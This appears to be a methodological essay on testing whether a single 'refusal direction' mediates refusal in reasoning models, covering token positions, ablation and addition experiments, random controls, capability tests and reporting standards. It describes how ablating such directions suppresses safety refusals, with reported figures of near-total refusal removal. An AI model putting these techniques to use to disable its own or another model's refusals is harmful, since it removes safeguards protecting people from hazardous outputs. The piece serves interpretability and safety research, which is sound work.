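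On a lenient view, the finding is that a single direction mediates refusal, and the token position is only part of the method. Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof, and they selected different positions for different models. In a chat model, the end of the prompt is also the last position before the answer. In a reasoning model, the reasoning comes between the two, and it isn't obvious which one is the equivalent position.

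The lenient view seems right about the claim in the paper's title, and the strict view about the explanation behind it. They conflict much less if a study reports separate results for the claim and the explanation. Experimenters should also state in advance whether "location" means the end of the prompt or the last position before the answer, since otherwise they could pick whichever one worked.

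No published result clearly matches this hypothetical model. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the prompt-end direction did worst, ablating that direction removed about three quarters of refusals on the full test set.

### Errors that hide a refusal direction

The easiest mistake is to copy a position index from one model to another. A script that reads position −5, the position selected for Llama-3 8B, runs without an error on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same number of layers. But in the distill's updated template, position −5 falls in the user's message, so the experimenter could easily conclude that the distill has no refusal direction.

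To catch an indexing error, the experimenter extracts a vector at every candidate position and layer, prints the token at each position, and tests all the vectors. If the vector from position −5 fails but one from a template token two places later works, the failure came from using the wrong index.

The drawback is that generating complete responses for every candidate takes a lot of compute. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) offers a possible shortcut, ranking layers by a discriminability index, $d'$. This is the distance between the two groups' means along the difference-in-means direction, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the means are 4 units apart and the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is 2. In open-ended generation, steering at the three layers with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 90 to 100% of the best possible gain, depending on the token used to train the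 vector.

With eight positions in a 32-layer model, testing only the three layers ranked highest by $d'$ at each position would reduce the number of vectors from 256 to 24. Using $d'$ to choose the position as well would be risky, because word choice and topic can also separate two groups. A few low-ranked layers are worth testing too, in case ranking layers by $d'$ doesn't carry over to refusal in reasoning models.

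With thinking on, a next-token metric can miss a working direction because the first token opens a thought whether the model will refuse or comply. Researchers can check the metric before relying on it by counting how many refusals and how many other responses begin with the chosen refusal tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) did this for questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, using 10 full responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B and 8 from Qwen3-8B. In both models, the tokens opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. Qwen3-8B presumably wasn't thinking in this test, since its responses would otherwise have begun with a thinking token. The same count with thinking on would show that the metric doesn't work there.

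Keeping the original chain of thought can also make a direction look weak. Someone who ran only the fixed-chain test by Yang and colleagues could have reported that steering largely fails in reasoning models, although steering reversed nearly all refusals when the model wrote a new chain. The two conditions measure different things, and the second is closer to the 2024 test because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a chat model writes its entire output under the intervention.

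Averaging over many tokens can dilute the signal. Ri and colleagues used the Fisher discriminant ratio to measure the gap between refused and answered responses. In all four of their main models, the ratio was high at the start of the chain, fell through the middle and recovered toward the end. An average over the chain therefore comes mostly from the tokens where the gap is smallest.

For example, suppose the difference in means has a refusal component of 5 in the first and last tenths of the chain and 1 in between, along with a topic component of 2 throughout. At either end, the vector is (5, 2), which is 22 degrees from the refusal axis. Averaged over the chain, it is (1.8, 2), which is 48 degrees away. Averaging isn't always this harmful, since the direction that worked best in the Llama distill was an average over the whole chain. Extracting separate vectors from the beginning, middle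 and end would show whether dilution is a problem in a particular model.

Comparing positions also requires using the same contrast set at each one, which the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues did not do. Restricting the set to prompts whose individual outcomes never vary keeps labels determined by chance from weakening the prompt-end direction, but it excludes the prompts where the chain of thought matters most.

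Scoring unfinished outputs as refusals makes a direction that disrupts the model look like one that only weakly suppresses refusal. This happened with the prompt-end direction in GPT-OSS-20B, where the intervention mainly failed to preserve normal output rather than to suppress refusal. Finished responses can cause the same problem. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, the judge should count an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, so some gibberish will look as if the model still refuses despite the intervention. Reporting refused, compliant and unusable responses separately avoids both problems.

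Each direction under comparison also needs its own capability test. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran benchmarks for only one of their two directions. Each test should use the same type of intervention, because Arditi and colleagues found that ablation disturbed ordinary text prediction less than methods based on activation addition did. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, requires control, preserved ability and robustness at one fixed setting, so a researcher cannot report strong control at one setting and little damage at another.

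Finally, a model that rarely refuses can't provide a fair test of suppression. In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, a post on a personal blog, Leung (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on two small chat models. Gemma 3 1B refused only about 40% of the harmful requests without intervention. Leung had set a minimum of 50% in advance, so he recorded the model as untestable instead of a failure. Both DeepSeek distills would fall below that minimum on the full test set of Yamaguchi and colleagues. They avoided the problem in their main test by using prompts that the models always refuse.

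### Errors that imitate a refusal direction

A harmfulness direction can pass an induction test indirectly. Adding it makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, and the model refuses because of that. The user-token direction that Zhao and colleagues added in Llama-3 probably worked this way.

This may not be a false replication, because a harmfulness direction that passes both the addition and the ablation test is a refusal direction in the functional sense. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm. The error is to conclude that the model represents its decision to refuse at the position where the vector was read. Reading a vector at one position and applying it only at others can help distinguish a harmfulness vector from one for the decision itself. The harmfulness vector should work best while the model processes the request, and the decision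 vector should still work later. This prediction depends on what the two vectors are supposed to represent, so it is best to combine this test with the reply-inversion test.

A direction read inside the chain of thought can also reflect refusal wording that the model has already written. Adding that direction could make the model write similar sentences and then act on them, which would look like successful induction of refusal.

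In a related result, Kazei concludes that the probe direction for "don't know" refusals in Qwen3-1.7B represents a late commitment to the opening words of the response, not information about the limits of the model's knowledge.

The wording of a chain of thought may not match its outcome. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence in the chains for 500 prompts as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Wherever a chain switched between refusal and compliance, they sampled 100 answers from the point before the switch and 100 from the point after. About 74% of the switches came when the outcome was already nearly certain, with at least 95% of answers on one side. A direction that tracks these sentences could therefore describe the text well but have little to do with what determines the answer.

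Comparing chains from the same prompt that lead to opposite outcomes, and reading their activations before the first explicit statement about refusing, reduces this problem. Some prompts supply several such pairs. Yamaguchi and colleagues print the results of five chains for each of six prompts. For each prompt, two chains led almost entirely to one outcome and three to the other, which gives six opposite pairs.

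The pairs can also be used to check whether the mean difference represents the individual cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between individual activation differences and their mean, and found that higher similarity predicted better steering. Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), and three others give (3, 4), (3, −4) and (3, 0). Both sets have a mean of (3, 0), but the average similarity is 0.97 in the first and 0.73 in the second, so the second is more likely to give an unreliable direction.

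Another error is to mistake prediction for causation. Even if activations at the end of the prompt predicted the outcome perfectly, that wouldn't show that the outcome was settled by then. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the outcome could be determined during the chain of thought and still be the same every time. Similarly, anyone who correctly works out 17 × 23 on paper will get 391, so the answer is predictable from the question even though the person finds it by doing the calculation.

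*Representation Without Control* (2026) studied an effect from behavioural economics rather than refusal. It found a readable representation of the effect in a Gemma model, but steering along it did not change the model's behaviour. This negative result came from one layer and the final token, so the paper proposes trying layers 14 to 22 and all token positions before drawing a general conclusion.

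When an intervention changes behaviour, any disturbance of the same size might have done so too. Leung tested this on his second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using random vectors of the same length as the extracted direction.

| Intervention | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% |
| Extracted direction, ablated | 0% | not tested |
| Random direction, ablated | 100% | not tested |
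| Extracted direction, added | not tested | 84% |
| Random direction, added | not tested | 9% |

A second run with newly sampled instructions gave the same pattern. But the random control is more convincing for addition than for ablation. Adding either vector moves the activation equally far, while ablation removes only the activation's existing component along the vector, which is very small for a random one. In 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. If activations on refused prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the refusal direction, ablating that direction removes a quarter of their squared length. A fairer control would ablate a difference-in-means direction that is unrelated to refusal, such as one between two harmless topics, and that removes a similar amount.

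The last error is to report the best of many candidates without testing it on new prompts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) avoids this when selecting the strength of its steering vectors. It splits the test instructions in half at random, chooses the strength on one half and reports the score on the other. It also gives the more flattering "oracle" score in parentheses, so readers can see how much the selection helped. An experimenter choosing among positions could do the same, and could also run the whole search on an equal number of random directions. The score of the best random direction would show how good a result the search can produce by chance.

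### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter has 100 harmful prompts that a reasoning model always refuses. She extracts one direction at the end of the prompt and another at the ends of sentences in the chain of thought. She uses the same contrast set for both and chooses the layers with a separate set of prompts. She then tests each direction in two runs, ablating it only at the prompt tokens in one and only at the tokens of the new chain and answer in the other. The invented results show how many of the 100 prompts the model then answers.

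| Direction read at | Ablated at prompt tokens | Ablated at chain and answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 20 | 80 |
| Inside the chain | 15 | 85 |

The score here depends on where she ablates, and the end of the prompt is a good place to read. Averaged over the two directions, the score is 17.5 for ablation at the prompt and 82.5 for ablation during the chain and answer. Averaged over the two ways of ablating, both directions score 50. If she had ablated each direction only where she read it, she would have seen 20 for the prompt-end direction and 85 for the chain-of-thought direction. Without the other two cells, she would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that refusal has moved into the chain and that the 2024 result fails on location.

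The five-point difference between 80 and 85 is too small to interpret. Using the formula for standard errors that Arditi and colleagues used, and treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.054$$

or 5.4 points. A capability test might separate the directions better. If ablating one lowered benchmark scores by 2% and ablating the other lowered them by 20%, the first would be the better replication despite its slightly lower score.

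The failure would be much more credible if the top row held 5 and 10 instead. The bottom row would show that the model, prompts and scoring can reveal a strong effect, so the weak results would have to come from the vector itself. There might still be a better vector at the end of the prompt, for example from a different contrast set.

A large difference in results between intervention positions can be real. *First Token Matters* trained an artificial token to make the distills answer more safely. The token reduced unsafe answers on StrongREJECT to 2.2% in the Llama-8B distill when placed at the start of the response. A token trained the same way but placed at the start of the prompt left the rate at 41.9%, slightly above the unmodified model's.

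### Whether searching makes the claim unfalsifiable

If researchers can keep trying positions until one works, the claim "there is a refusal direction somewhere" is close to unfalsifiable in practice. A long chain of thought offers tens of thousands of candidate vectors, and a researcher who found nothing in such an open-ended search could always try a different prompt, average or contrast set.

A bounded search doesn't have this problem. The claim is then that at least one vector from a stated grid will pass stated tests on prompts not used in the selection. If none does, the claim is false for that grid. Leung wrote such a rule into his code before running it on a model. Ablation had to lower refusal of harmful requests by at least 50 percentage points from the baseline, and by at least 25 points relative to the random direction. Addition had to raise refusal of harmless requests by the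 same margins. He chose these margins by judgement, but he couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

The test should also get harder to pass as the grid gets larger. The best of 1,000 random directions will usually score higher than the best of 100, so testing more random directions when there are more real candidates raises the score that the best real direction has to beat.

The claim has several parts, which also helps distinguish real replications from false ones. Inducing refusal is fairly easy, since a strong enough push toward the words "I cannot" will produce something that looks like a refusal. A direction that also stops refusals when removed and leaves the model's other abilities intact is much harder to find, and a search over positions could easily fail to find one. Location can be tested separately, because finding a direction in the chain of thought doesn't support the claim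 that one can be read at the end of the prompt.

### What others need to repeat the test

A model name, a layer number and "the last token" aren't enough for someone else to repeat an extraction. A report should include the following:

- The exact model and template versions, the system prompt, whether thinking was on, and the token IDs of one complete prompt with the reading position marked.
- The layer, whether counting starts at 0 or 1, and whether the activation comes before or after the layer's attention and MLP.
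- The contrast set, including the size of each group, how the researchers labelled prompts or chains, which ones they discarded, and who or what wrote the chains.
- Any averaging over tokens, and whether long chains count for more than short ones.
- The type of intervention, the layers and tokens where it applies, and for addition, the vector's length and multiplier.
- Whether the model kept its original chain, wrote a new one or had none, along with the sampling settings and token limit.
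- The judge, the text it saw, its error rate on hand-labelled responses, and separate counts of refused, compliant and unusable outputs.
- The number of candidates, the prompts used to choose among them, and the scores for the whole grid, including the positions that failed.
- Refusal rates without intervention on both harmful and harmless prompts, the results for control directions, and a capability test for every direction.

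Researchers can do all of this without publishing harmful text. Leung's code saves refusal rates and a figure but no generated responses. By default, it runs on a synthetic model with a known direction planted in it, so others can check whether the extraction procedure recovers that direction before they apply it to a real model.
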